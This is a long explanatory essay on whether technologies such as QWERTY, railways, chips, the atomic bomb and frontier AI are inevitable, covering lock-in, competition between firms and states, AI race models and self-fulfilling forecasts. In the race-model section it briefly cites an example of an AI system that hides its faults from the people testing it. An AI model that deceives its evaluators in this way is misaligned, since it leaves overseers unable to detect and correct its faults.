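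Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior. Their later article *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996) describes a Navy study in which fourteen typists who retrained on the Dvorak keyboard became 75 per cent faster, against 28 per cent for eighteen who practised on QWERTY. But the Navy compared the Dvorak group's first test with its last, while for the QWERTY group it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four. Averaging the first four tests alone cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Dvorak held the patent on his keyboard and, according to Earle Strong, a later investigator, had also run the experiment.

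Strong ran his own test for the US government in the 1950s. Ten typists needed well over 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to type as fast on the Dvorak keyboard as they had on QWERTY. He then compared their further progress with that of ten equally skilled typists practising on QWERTY, and the QWERTY group improved faster. Liebowitz and Margolis also found newspaper reports of typing contests from the late 1880s in which typists on rival machines did very well. One man typed 142 words a minute for five minutes on a Caligraph, which had a different layout.

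The title of David's reply, *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* (1999), suggests that he was not persuaded. Galbraith and Kay defended the original design in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025). They report that typing a 145,000-word book by Mark Twain on an early QWERTY machine would have used neighbouring arms for successive letters only 146 times, compared with 2,358 times with Dvorak's layout. QWERTY was therefore an excellent solution to the jamming problem of the 1870s, but David's argument was about the 1890s, when manufacturers no longer needed it.

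Liebowitz and Margolis are more convincing about speed. If retraining had paid for itself in ten days, large employers would probably not have ignored it for decades. Their evidence does much less to weaken David's account of how typists and offices came to agree on one layout. Strong's result even illustrates part of that account, since experienced typists lost more than a month by switching. The keyboard is therefore a good example of people's training holding a standard in place, even though that standard was not clearly a mistake.

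Laboratory experiments have not settled the matter either. The economics blog Marginal Revolution, in *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009), quotes Hossain and Morgan, who ran sixty contests between competing platforms. Their subjects never got stuck on the inferior platform, even when it had a head start. Heggedal and Helland (2012) repeated the experiment and got the same result, but the result disappeared when they made seemingly harmless changes to the payoffs. Whether people escape from a bad choice may depend on details that would go unrecorded in a real market.

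### The same songs in eight separate markets

Nobody can rerun the history of the typewriter to see how often QWERTY would win, but Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, built a market that they could run several times at once. On their website, 14,341 participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some chose without knowing what anyone else had chosen. The researchers divided the rest among eight "worlds" (Live Science, *The Science of Hit Songs*). These participants could see how many times earlier members of their own world had downloaded each song, but not what happened in the other worlds.

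In the worlds where people saw the download counts, popular songs were more popular, and unpopular songs less popular, than among people who chose alone. When the researchers made the counts more prominent by ranking the songs in order of downloads, this inequality grew. But different songs became hits in different worlds. Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, which ranked 26th among people who chose alone but came first in one of the eight worlds and 40th in another.

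Anyone who understood the experiment's set-up could have predicted that a few songs would take an outsized share of downloads in every world. But they could not have predicted the winners by studying the songs, because all eight worlds had the same songs and different winners. Quality did limit the outcomes. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, so Live Science overstates the result when it reports that songs became popular regardless of their quality.

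Salganik and Watts followed this with *Leading the Herd Astray*, an experiment with 12,207 participants in which they showed people false download counts that reversed the songs' order of popularity. For most songs the false popularity became real, but some of the best songs recovered. *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how such a recovery might work. If enough people resist the crowd and choose the better option, they give later arrivals a reason to do the same, and that option can regain the lead.

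A bad career choice can waste years, while a bad song wastes a few minutes, so graduates have more reason than listeners to investigate before following others. But graduates also gain employers and colleagues from the people who entered a field earlier, whereas listeners gained nothing from the mere fact that others had downloaded the same song. Careers combine the social influence of the music experiment with the increasing returns of Arthur's model. We can observe only one history of the AI labour market, so we know that people are gathering there, but not in how many other histories they would have chosen something else.

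### The movement of people into AI companies

People were moving from universities to AI companies long before ChatGPT. In *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023), Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson report that about 21 per cent of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2004, and almost 70 per cent did in 2020. Companies hired eight times as many AI academics in 2020 as in 2006. Stanford University's AI Index shows a similar shift in the United States and Canada. In 2011 industry and universities each hired about 41 per cent of new AI PhDs, but by 2022 industry hired about 71 per cent and universities about 20 per cent.

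The companies have grown very quickly. OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023 and roughly 4,000 by the end of 2025. The Wall Street Journal, which reported the later figure, put their average pay in shares at about $1.5 million for that year. In June 2025 OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered members of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief replied that only a few senior people had received offers on that scale. Drago repeats a report that one researcher turned down $1 billion from Meta and accepted after it added another $500 million. Meta has disputed press accounts of such an offer.

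Drago takes these sums as evidence that money does not easily turn into progress, because so few people can do the most advanced work. This looks like a case of diminishing returns. Arthur's example is hydroelectric power, which becomes more expensive as builders use up the good sites for dams. Experienced researchers similarly become more expensive to employ. The shortage slows companies down for a while, but the high pay also helps attract students to the field, and they will eventually end the shortage.

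Higher pay may do less to increase the number of people working on advanced models when companies are competing for people who already work on AI. The investment firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as engineers at Anthropic were to leave for OpenAI. Between Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly eleven to one. These moves shift talent between companies without adding anyone to the field, which grows when a doctoral student joins a company or a physicist retrains.

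Researchers can't tell from the number of people who left universities for companies whether they imitated one another or responded separately to the same facts. Everybody could see that AI was improving quickly and that the companies had computing power universities couldn't afford. To measure imitation, researchers would have to compare similar graduates whose classmates or supervisors made different choices. Both causes were probably at work, because each departure left a university with one less teacher and colleague, which made staying a little less attractive for everybody else.

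### Different reasons for doing the same work

The staff of an AI company can agree on what to build without agreeing on why, just as Granovetter notes that two people with the same threshold may have quite different politics. In 2015 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a meeting that he expected governments to misuse the technology. The New Yorker reported that when the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked why he continued, Hinton answered that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". Others join for the pay, or because they hope to cure diseases. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, suggests in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that AI could fit fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology into five to ten.

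National advantage is another motive. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States and its allies must reach superintelligence before China does. Anthropic gives safety as its reason, arguing in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that some dangers may appear only in very capable systems, so researchers need access to such systems to study them.

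All of these people want a more capable general model. An engineer who finds a way to train one with half the computing power helps the doctor, the investor, the general and the safety researcher, whatever her own reason for working there. Their disagreements matter more when the company decides what to release, whom to sell it to and how much testing to do, but by then most of their shared work is finished.

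People could have pursued some of these goals without building general models. Someone who wants to cure diseases could work on narrow systems such as DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and someone who is merely curious can learn a great deal from small models. Safety researchers can study models that already exist. General models attract these people partly because so much money, computing power and talent are already devoted to them, as Arthur's model would predict. People who seek national advantage or profit are harder to redirect because they have a direct interest in having the strongest system.

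### From DeepMind to Mechanize

Founding a company is also a career choice, and it can change the options of many other people. When Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, hardly any investors took artificial general intelligence seriously, so the founders had no obvious race to join. In a 2011 interview on the forum LessWrong, Legg called AI his "number one risk for this century", ahead of an engineered pathogen. He and his colleagues thought that people who took the danger seriously should be among those who built the technology. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and the founders reportedly made an ethics board a condition of the sale.

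That purchase was the reason for founding OpenAI. On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk in a message later made public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Altman said he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a Manhattan Project for AI in which a non-profit would hold the technology for the world. He thought many of the fifty best researchers would join if the pay was similar to a start-up's.

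Altman treats the arrival of AI as certain but the question of who will build it as open. Google had already bought the leading laboratory and employed many of the best-known researchers. Altman's answer was a second organisation, which had to attract the same people, and the competition immediately began to push up their pay. On the day OpenAI announced itself in December 2015, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make huge counter-offers to the whole team, and suggested raising everyone's pay by 100,000 to 200,000 dollars a year. Two months later Musk wrote that they would "get whipped by Deepmind" unless they hired the best people in the world. OpenAI's tax return for 2016 records more than 1.9 million dollars in pay for Ilya Sutskever, its research director, who had come from Google.

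OpenAI was therefore founded in response to a race and intensified it. Some of its early staff would otherwise have done similar work at Google, so hiring them only changed where they worked. But the non-profit also raised roughly 130 million dollars from donors who would hardly have given the money to Google, and it gave researchers another well-paid place to go. The founders argued that OpenAI would spread the benefits and power of the technology more widely. They announced that it would not need to make a financial return, and Altman had told Musk in June 2015 that a future in which many people held the technology seemed safest. Their argument became weaker after 2019, when OpenAI created a for-profit arm to pay for larger models.

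Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Its *Core Views* warn that rapid progress may set off competitive races in which companies or countries deploy untrustworthy AI systems. Anthropic nevertheless decided to build AI models itself, to study them and to influence how others behave. It said it did "not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It could cite as evidence that it trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 but did not release it until March 2023, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT.

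Amodei calls his strategy a "race to the top", in which a company does something responsible and its rivals feel pressure to copy it. Some evidence supports this. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied stronger models to stricter safeguards, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind both published comparable frameworks within the next eight months. But rivals can copy products as readily as policies. Anthropic also brought a lot of new investment into the field and became another large employer. Its founders could reasonably reply that they wanted to change how the race was run rather than make it smaller.

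The founders of Mechanize came from the research group Epoch AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected reactions to their announcement in *You Better Mechanize*. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who campaigns for limits on AI, said that many of the world's biggest companies were already trying to automate most work and that Mechanize was joining the same race. Richard Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI, was disturbed that people who had built measurements of AI as a public good were now using that experience to speed up AI development. Tamay Besiroglu, one of the founders, disputed that the group had ever belonged to the AI safety community. An acquaintance agreed with him, saying that the founders had discussed the risks in good faith but had never seemed opposed to faster progress.

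Mechanize's founders defended haste for the sake of the abundance they expected, whereas Altman in 2015 had defended OpenAI as a safer alternative to a dangerous rival. In an interview that Mowshowitz discusses, they also said they did not expect an AI that could do everything a remote worker does until 2040 to 2045, which made haste seem less dangerous to them than to their critics. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh welcomed the company as a possible move away from superintelligence and towards specialised AI. Ngo replied that few companies had ever proposed a more general product, since Mechanize wanted to teach models to carry out long tasks, cooperate with others and change their priorities when something went wrong.

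Mechanize's purpose was to enlarge the effort. Aguirre observed that the giants were already pursuing the same goal, which suggests that one small firm might make very little difference. But a firm that supplies several AI developers can speed up all of them at once. Mechanize's first investors included Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic.

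## How competition makes others follow

A person who dislikes a technology can usually refuse to work on it. A company or country can also refuse, but it may then face rivals that didn't. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe uses this pressure to explain history's long-run patterns. A well-known objection to determinism is that a new technology opens a door but forces nobody to walk through. Dafoe accepts the image and adds that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

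### From an open door to a forced choice

When a technology first becomes available, many groups are free to adopt or reject it. Then one group adopts it and uses the advantage it gains, perhaps cheaper goods or a stronger army, to win customers, land or concessions from its neighbours. The neighbours can now either adopt the technology too or lose resources to the group that did. The technology spreads in both cases, even though only the first adopter had a free choice.

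The size of the advantage determines how long the others can go without adopting the technology. Suppose ten groups start with equal resources and one adopts it. If the adopter's resources grow by a factor of 1 + g each year relative to everyone else's, it will own half of the total after ln 9/ln(1 + g) years. That takes 12 years if g is 20 per cent, 45 years at 5 per cent, and about 220 years at 1 per cent. People in the other nine groups and their grandchildren could ignore a disadvantage of 1 per cent for their whole lives.

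Dafoe describes several layers of selection. In the innermost layers, what people build depends on their own psychology and the culture around them. An artist can invent a new kind of art without anyone's permission, but to spread it everywhere she needs money and must avoid provoking too much opposition. Societies also compete for resources, and a rich one may still lose its land to a better-armed neighbour. In his thesis, Dafoe made the natural environment the outermost layer, because a civilisation can beat all its rivals and then ruin the land it lives on.

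The outer layers often leave some room for choice. Dafoe takes an example from Hughes's history of electric power. Britain long relied on small local power stations, which Hughes thought suited the country's idea of democracy because each locality controlled its own supply. It moved to a national grid only when the cost of the local system became excessive. Dafoe dates the change to the Second World War, but in 1926 Parliament created a board to build the grid, and most of it was working by the mid-1930s. The First World War fits his argument better, because it had shown how badly the local systems served the arms factories. On either date, the British kept a costlier system for decades because they preferred it.

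Groups rarely wait for a rival to ruin them before they change. A government can study a neighbour's army and reform its own before any war begins. Dafoe calls this vicarious selection, and compares it to aircraft designers testing a wing in a wind tunnel instead of building aeroplanes and watching them crash. It helps to explain why historians who study particular decisions seldom see competition at work. Most countries are at peace in any given year, even though military competition is pervasive over centuries.

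It also makes the theory harder to test. If a minister builds a railway because he fears invasion, one historian can credit competition and another the minister's ideology, and Dafoe admits that both readings are possible. Wiblin objected that Britain has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, so fear of a French invasion hardly affects its housing policy. Dafoe agreed that military competition has declined a lot, but he thinks a warning about losing ground to an adversary can still help push through domestic reforms in almost any country.

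### Tokugawa Japan and its guns

To separate competition from ideology, Dafoe looked for a society that had deliberately resisted competitive pressure, and chose Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who held power from the early seventeenth century until the 1860s. As he tells it, they restored a feudal order with the samurai at the top, gathered the gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, and the Japanese eventually lost the technology. This lasted for roughly two centuries. Then in 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived with steamships that could move against the wind. He demonstrated his cannon, demanded trade, and promised to return with more ships.

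Fifteen years of upheaval followed, ending with the Meiji Restoration of 1868, when a new government took power in the emperor's name and sent people abroad to study Western industry. Japan opened its first railway in 1872 and defeated Russia in a major war in 1905. Wiblin adds that the sea had let Japan delay so long, since a country on the Asian steppe that neglected its weapons would have had much less time.

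The part about guns is doubtful. English-speaking writers mostly took it from a 1979 book by Noel Perrin, a professor of English, who argued that the Japanese had almost entirely stopped using guns after 1637. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, reports that Japanese historians have dismissed this claim because the archives contradict it. Villagers kept guns to hunt and to protect their crops from boar and deer, and they seem to have owned more of them than the warriors did. In 1687, villagers in the Matsumoto domain had over 1,000 guns, while its warriors had 200. On Shiiba mountain, 955 households owned 436 guns in 1745, and the number of guns had risen to 586 by 1836. Some historians outside Japan also reject Perrin's account, including Howell (2009) in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan*.

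The shoguns controlled gunmaking by requiring permission for new orders and paying stipends to gunsmiths, and production fell steeply in the later seventeenth century. *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, by the blogger lupusyonderboy, quotes Alexander Astroth's argument that once the regional lords had no way of obtaining guns, the shogunate had no need to produce any itself. Japan therefore gave up the race to improve its guns. This did not require people to forget what they knew about guns, because with no rival army to fear, they had little reason to replace an old matchlock that still frightened boar.

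This corrected history arguably suits Dafoe's theory better than his own version. In *Five Myths about Early Modern Japan*, Smith identifies the absence of foreign war as the critical difference between the Tokugawa state and the states of Europe. Smith also rejects the familiar view that the country was sealed. Foreign trade flourished until the end of the seventeenth century, and in 1721 the shogun lifted a ban on Chinese translations of Western books, as long as they did not discuss Christianity. By the end of the eighteenth century, Japanese scholars were reading Dutch texts in the original. Ignorance of the West therefore cannot fully explain why Japan industrialised so late, and the lack of foreign pressure probably explains more.

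But Western power alone does not explain the change as well as Dafoe suggests. Some Japanese had acted on the threat before it reached them. After Britain defeated China in the Opium War of 1839 to 1842, the domain of Saga built a furnace from a Dutch manual and was casting iron cannon by the time Perry arrived. China moved more slowly, even though it had lost that war. Its government bought the country's first working railway and tore it up in 1877, five years after Japan opened one. Both countries faced the same Western navies, so the difference in speed must have come largely from their domestic politics.

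### Twenty technologies over two centuries

To test whether competition usually speeds up the adoption of technology, we need data from many countries and a measure of how much competition they faced. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad collected figures on the use of twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. They wanted to explain why many countries adopt many technologies quickly in some periods and slowly in others.

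Their theory starts from the observation that new machines hurt some people. Canal owners, for example, lose money to railways and lobby the government to block them. A government that feels safe may well give in, but one that fears a foreign challenge has a reason to overrule the lobby. Stalin expressed this fear in 1931, when he said that the Soviet Union was 50 or 100 years behind the advanced countries and would "go under" if it did not catch up in ten years.

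Milner and Solstad argue that fear of rival states matters most when countries are closely matched. In their formal model, two states in a dispute each choose to escalate or back down. If one is far stronger, the weaker backs down, and a few more railways would not have changed the result. If they are nearly equal, both escalate, and a small gain in strength improves the odds of winning. Governments therefore gain more from new technology when power is spread evenly.

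An index of the spread of power combines each state's share of the world's population, city dwellers, soldiers, military spending, energy use, and iron and steel production. If π_i is state i's average share across these six measures and n is the number of states, the index is √[(Σπ_i² − 1/n)/(1 − 1/n)]. It equals zero when all states are equally powerful and one when a single state has everything.

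When the index of power concentration was at its average, about 0.28, use of a technology per person grew by 4.26 per cent a year. When the index was one standard deviation lower, at about 0.24, the expected rate was 5.6 per cent, about 31 per cent faster. Over twenty years, use would grow 2.3-fold at the average rate and roughly threefold at the higher one. When the index is one standard deviation above average, the same estimate implies a rate of about 2.9 per cent, and use would not quite double in twenty years.

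These estimates look more precise than they are. The main analysis has 82,567 observations, but the index has only one value a year for the whole world, so the evidence about competition comes from 188 years. Anything else that changed worldwide in the same years could produce a similar pattern. Milner and Solstad controlled for wars, civil wars, how democratic each country was, and how much technology its neighbours used. They also averaged all the data by year and found the same relationship. In that analysis, the index alone accounted for about 40 per cent of the variation in the global pace of adoption.

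Causation could also run the other way, since industrial technology makes countries powerful, and the index even counts steel and energy use as power. The result held when Milner and Solstad removed those two components. They also used Granger tests to check whether past values of one series help to predict another. Past concentration helped to predict adoption, but past adoption did not help to predict concentration. This is evidence about timing and cannot rule out a third cause behind both. Milner and Solstad accept that power and technology probably influence each other over longer periods.

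Sweden's decision to fund railways is a good example of a country acting on a threat before anyone had attacked it. The Swedish parliament had debated and rejected state funding for more than 25 years, and private attempts in the 1840s had failed. Opponents worried about the expense, and some warned that trains would spread cholera. In October 1853 the Crimean War broke out more than a thousand miles away. The parliament that met the following month soon agreed to pay for railways, and one leading supporter compared them to fortifications. The military value of trains had been known for years, but politicians now felt a more urgent need for it. By the early 1870s railways took almost 15 per cent of government revenue.

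Researchers can test Dafoe's mechanism, although defenders of inevitability have been accused of making claims that nothing could disprove. If countries adopt technology because they fear each other, the effect should be stronger for technologies that help in a conflict. Milner and Solstad found that the effect grew by about 20 per cent when they left out televisions and cash machines. This supports the theory only modestly, because the comparison depends on two technologies.

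The findings only partly support the view that competition makes technology inevitable. They suggest that rivalry pushes countries to adopt new technologies, but that the strength of this push varies greatly from one period to another. Concentrated power can slow the spread of technology by restricting supply as well as by weakening demand. A few dominant states can agree to withhold a technology more easily than many rivals can, and during the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to limit the spread of nuclear technology. Milner and Solstad think such restrictions matter particularly for missile guidance and chip-making machines, and that their general theory may apply less well to these cases. They found no link between the concentration of power and when the twenty technologies were invented, so their results apply only to adoption.

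### Races in which caution costs speed

Competition can also change how carefully people build a technology they would have built anyway. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

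A team that adds a little safety makes its own victory more valuable but less likely. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, these two effects balance when every team chooses a safety level of s = μ/(ne), where n is the number of teams, e is the enmity between them, and μ is how much differences in skill matter. If that figure exceeds 1, every team chooses complete safety. Safety therefore falls as the number of teams or their enmity increases. It rises with μ because a team gains less by reducing safety when skill matters more.

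Suppose that μ is 2 and that each team considers losing as bad as a disaster, so e is 1. Two teams that know nothing about either team's capability will both choose complete safety. If each learns its own capability, the average chance of disaster rises to 33 per cent, and if each also learns its rival's, it rises to 42 per cent. A team that discovers it is weak can win only by taking risks, and a leader who sees a rival close behind has to take risks to stay ahead. With five teams, the chance of disaster is 60 per cent when no team knows any capabilities, and about 67 per cent whether teams know only their own or everyone's.

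Reducing enmity makes disaster much less likely. If the five ignorant teams minded losing only half as much as a disaster, the chance of disaster would fall from 60 to 20 per cent. Adding teams can even make the race safer when the teams hardly mind losing. If μ is 1, e is 0.05 and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the average risk from about 37 to 31 per cent. The best of five teams is likely to be more capable than the best of two, and a more capable team has less need to take risks to win.

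Later models change some of these assumptions. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager found in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024) that information about rivals can raise or lower the risk. Teams that learn they are almost level take more chances, while a team that learns it is far ahead can slow down.

*To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts, 2020) models developers who copy whichever strategy is doing better. Careless developers work k times as fast as careful ones, but with probability p they suffer a disaster that wipes out their gains. When the prize for finishing first is large, everyone would do better in a careful population if p is above 1 − 1/k, but carelessness still spreads as long as p is below 1 − 1/(3k). If cutting corners makes a developer 50 per cent faster, then at any risk between 33 and 78 per cent each developer's best choice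 helps to produce an outcome that most of them would prefer to avoid. Below 33 per cent, developers in the model do better if they are all careless, but only because a disaster harms no one except the developer who suffers it. If bystanders were harmed too, caution would be the better choice at a lower risk.

The weakest assumption in all of these models is that safety only puts a developer at a disadvantage. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that an AI assistant has to behave as its users intend or it will be a bad product, so the market already rewards much of the work on safety. He suggests that without any researchers motivated by safety, the standard method of training assistants on human feedback might have arrived about two years later. The models fit better where customers can't see the problem in time. Dafoe's example is a system that hides its faults from the people testing it, a problem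 that may not become a commercial concern until the danger is serious.

### AI companies and governments in 2025 and 2026

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time, watch each other closely. In December 2025, after Google had released its Gemini 3 model, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company faced a "code red". He postponed work on advertising and other products so that staff could focus on improving ChatGPT. Public tests let each company see within days how its rivals are doing, so these developers most closely resemble the teams in the version of the race model in which teams know everyone's capability. In that version, the leader's level of safety is proportional to its lead, and leads in AI often last only months.

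Some developers have written this reaction into their policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allows the company to relax its safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had really changed, and would announce the decision publicly. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training a model if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Both decisions make one company's caution depend on what others do, though neither shows that the companies' models became more dangerous.

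The race model exaggerates the stakes for companies in one respect, because several of them can earn money from AI at the same time. A developer that comes second this month still has customers. But it has to persuade investors to pay for its next model, and if it falls far behind, it may not get another chance. So it has a strong reason to keep up, even if it doesn't believe that the first AI will dominate the world.

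Businesses that use AI face a weaker version of the same pressure, and they may adopt a tool before they know whether it helps. In early 2025 METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI, asked 16 experienced programmers to complete 246 tasks and allowed them to use AI on about half. The programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, but believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. AI tools have improved greatly since then, so the result is a poor guide to programming today. It still shows that in the short run people compete on the advantage they expect. If they are wrong, it may take years for rivals' profits or bankruptcies to make that clear.

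Governments have also treated adoption as a contest. The US *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 opens by declaring a race for global dominance and calls for a "try-first" culture in American industry. The following month, China's State Council set a target for smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70 per cent of their potential users by 2027. Both plans resemble the behaviour Milner and Solstad describe, in which governments facing a close rival remove obstacles to a technology.

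At the same time, the United States and its allies have been restricting China's supply of advanced chips and the machines that make them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Netherlands has never licensed these machines for export to China. This restriction works because one firm controls the technology. Restrictions on the chips themselves are harder to maintain because the companies that design them lose a large market. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China in return for the US government receiving a quarter of the revenue. Milner and Solstad describe the same general dilemma, in which a state wants to keep its technological lead but strong competition also raises what its rivals will pay for the technology.

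### When a group can afford to refuse

Dafoe's mechanism forces others to follow only if the technology gives a net advantage in whatever the groups are competing for. A machine that makes life more pleasant but adds nothing to a country's income or defence may spread because people like it, but rivals without it won't fall behind. Competition also has little effect on the choice between two designs that work equally well. If AI tools that assist workers turned out to be as productive as agents that replace them, a country could choose either and keep up. Barnett and colleagues deny that the tools could be as productive, so their argument depends on a prediction about productivity that the existence of competition doesn't establish.

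The rivals must also be able to use the technology. A country without advanced chips, electricity or trained engineers cannot match a leader in AI. It then becomes dependent on the leader or loses to it, and only a few competitors may have the technology. This affects who gains from AI, even if it doesn't affect whether somebody builds it.

Finally, the pressure weakens if the competitors can make and enforce an agreement. The Tokugawa shoguns restrained an arms race among their own lords for more than two centuries. They controlled the gunsmiths and made every lord spend alternate years in the capital, where his family stayed as hostages while he was away. A victor imposed this restraint, and few modern governments could copy it, but it shows that armed rivals need not keep improving their weapons forever. The system failed to protect Japan from Perry because it had never bound the United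 States. A limit on AI would have the same weakness if it left out any company or country able to build comparable systems.

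## When people act on the belief that it is inevitable

Companies and governments respond to what they expect a rival to do, so they can end up racing a rival that doesn't exist. If enough people act on an expectation, they may even make it come true. Merton described this pattern in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), more than a decade before his work on multiple discovery. He defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as an initially false belief about a situation that leads the people who hold it to act in a way that makes it true.

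Merton's example of a self-fulfilling prophecy is an imaginary bank in 1932. The bank is sound, but a rumour spreads that it cannot pay its depositors. They rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails because no bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once. Anyone who spread the rumour can then cite the failure as proof that they were right all along. Predicting a comet's return, by contrast, has no effect on its orbit. Merton also mentions predictions that people make false by reacting to them, as when a warning frightens them into preventing a disaster.

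Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, adds that a belief counts as a self-fulfilling prophecy only if at least some of the people involved misunderstand what happened and think they merely foresaw an outcome that they helped to cause. British drivers keep left because they expect other drivers to do so, but Biggs does not count this because the drivers know it is only a convention.

The process might begin when a respected engineer predicts that a new machine will exist within ten years. Investors who believe her put money in early, hoping to own a share of whichever company succeeds. Companies use the money to hire, and students choose the field because it has jobs. Legislators who think they cannot stop the machine write rules for its use instead of debating whether anyone should build it. When the machine arrives, people remember the engineer as a good forecaster, though her prediction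 helped bring it about.

Suppose a machine has a 10 per cent chance of being built within ten years if hardly anyone believes it will be, and an 80 per cent chance if most investors do. A forecast of either figure will be right if everyone believes it. Widespread belief therefore raises the chance by 70 percentage points. If the chance were 80 per cent whatever people believed, belief would have no effect. An observer could see a confident forecast followed by the machine in either case, so that sequence alone does not show whether belief had an effect.

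### Moore's law as a shared target

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip company Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year, and predicted that this would continue for another decade. In 1975 he revised the rate to every two years. Chip companies then began to plan around this pace. From the early 1990s the American industry published a joint roadmap, which became international at the end of the decade. It listed the sizes that chip features should reach in each of the next fifteen years, and the problems engineers would have to solve first.

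The roadmap helped because no company can make a new generation of chips alone. A firm needs years to develop lenses for printing circuits, and it will lose money if the light sources and chemicals used with them aren't ready at the same time. The roadmap set a common date, so each supplier could invest with some confidence that the others would too. Every chipmaker could also see from it how fast its rivals meant to go. Moore came to describe his law as more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, since companies expected to lose their customers if they fell behind the pace it predicted.

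The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues estimated in 2020 that doubling the density of chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. They treat the rate of growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their average productivity. Density grew by about 35 per cent a year throughout, so with the original number of researchers it would by now be growing at about 2 per cent a year and doubling every 36 years. This calculation exaggerates the slowdown, because fewer researchers would have used up the easy improvements more slowly. But it shows that growth stayed steady because companies kept spending more to sustain it.

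Chip companies could do this only because of some unusual physics. For decades a smaller transistor was also faster, cheaper and less power-hungry, so buyers of each generation of chips paid for the next. Planning did not help where physical limits got in the way. Intel expected the design of its Pentium 4 processor to reach about 10 gigahertz, but the chips ran too hot and it stopped at 3.8 in 2004. The number of transistors kept rising while clock speeds hardly moved for years, although the same companies had believed in both trends.

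Coordination therefore probably explains much of the regularity of Moore's law, while physics and demand explain why there was progress to coordinate. Competition also mattered, since in the late 1990s the leading companies moved to a new generation every two years when the roadmap allowed three. By Biggs's definition the engineers were more like drivers keeping left than like panicking depositors, because they knew they were working to a schedule. Outsiders who took the trend for a law of nature misunderstood it.

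### The race for the atomic bomb

Unlike chip companies, which could see their competitors, the physicists who began work on the atomic bomb had to guess what theirs were doing. In December 1938 chemists in Berlin split the uranium nucleus. If each split released enough neutrons to split more nuclei, the result would be a chain reaction and possibly an enormous explosion. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had thought of chain reactions in 1933, after fleeing Germany, and he now feared that the Nazis would build a bomb first.

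Szilard tried to slow them down by keeping results secret. On 2 February 1939, according to his recollections in *The Intellectual Migration*, he wrote to Frédéric Joliot, the leading nuclear physicist in France. He proposed that British, French and American physicists discuss the matter privately and publish nothing if uranium turned out to emit neutrons. Experiments in New York soon detected the neutrons. Enrico Fermi, who had run one of the experiments, wanted to publish, but after a long argument with Szilard and Edward Teller he agreed to go along with the majority.

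Joliot's team published its results anyway. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the American government's official account, leading British and American physicists had agreed to a voluntary ban on publication. Joliot refused, apparently because an American journal had printed one letter sent before everyone had joined the agreement. Most physicists then kept publishing for about another year. In April 1939, within days of a second French paper, two scientists in Hamburg wrote to the German army about a possible nuclear explosive.

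Secrecy worked better from 1940, when Gregory Breit proposed a committee to control publication in American journals. Fermi had measured how many neutrons carbon absorbs and found that graphite could help sustain a chain reaction. He lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold the figure, but a senior colleague at Columbia took Szilard's side. In Germany, Walther Bothe tested impure graphite and concluded that graphite would not work, and the German project relied on scarce heavy water. Historians disagree about how much difference this made, because other German scientists suspected the impurities and army officials thought pure graphite too expensive.

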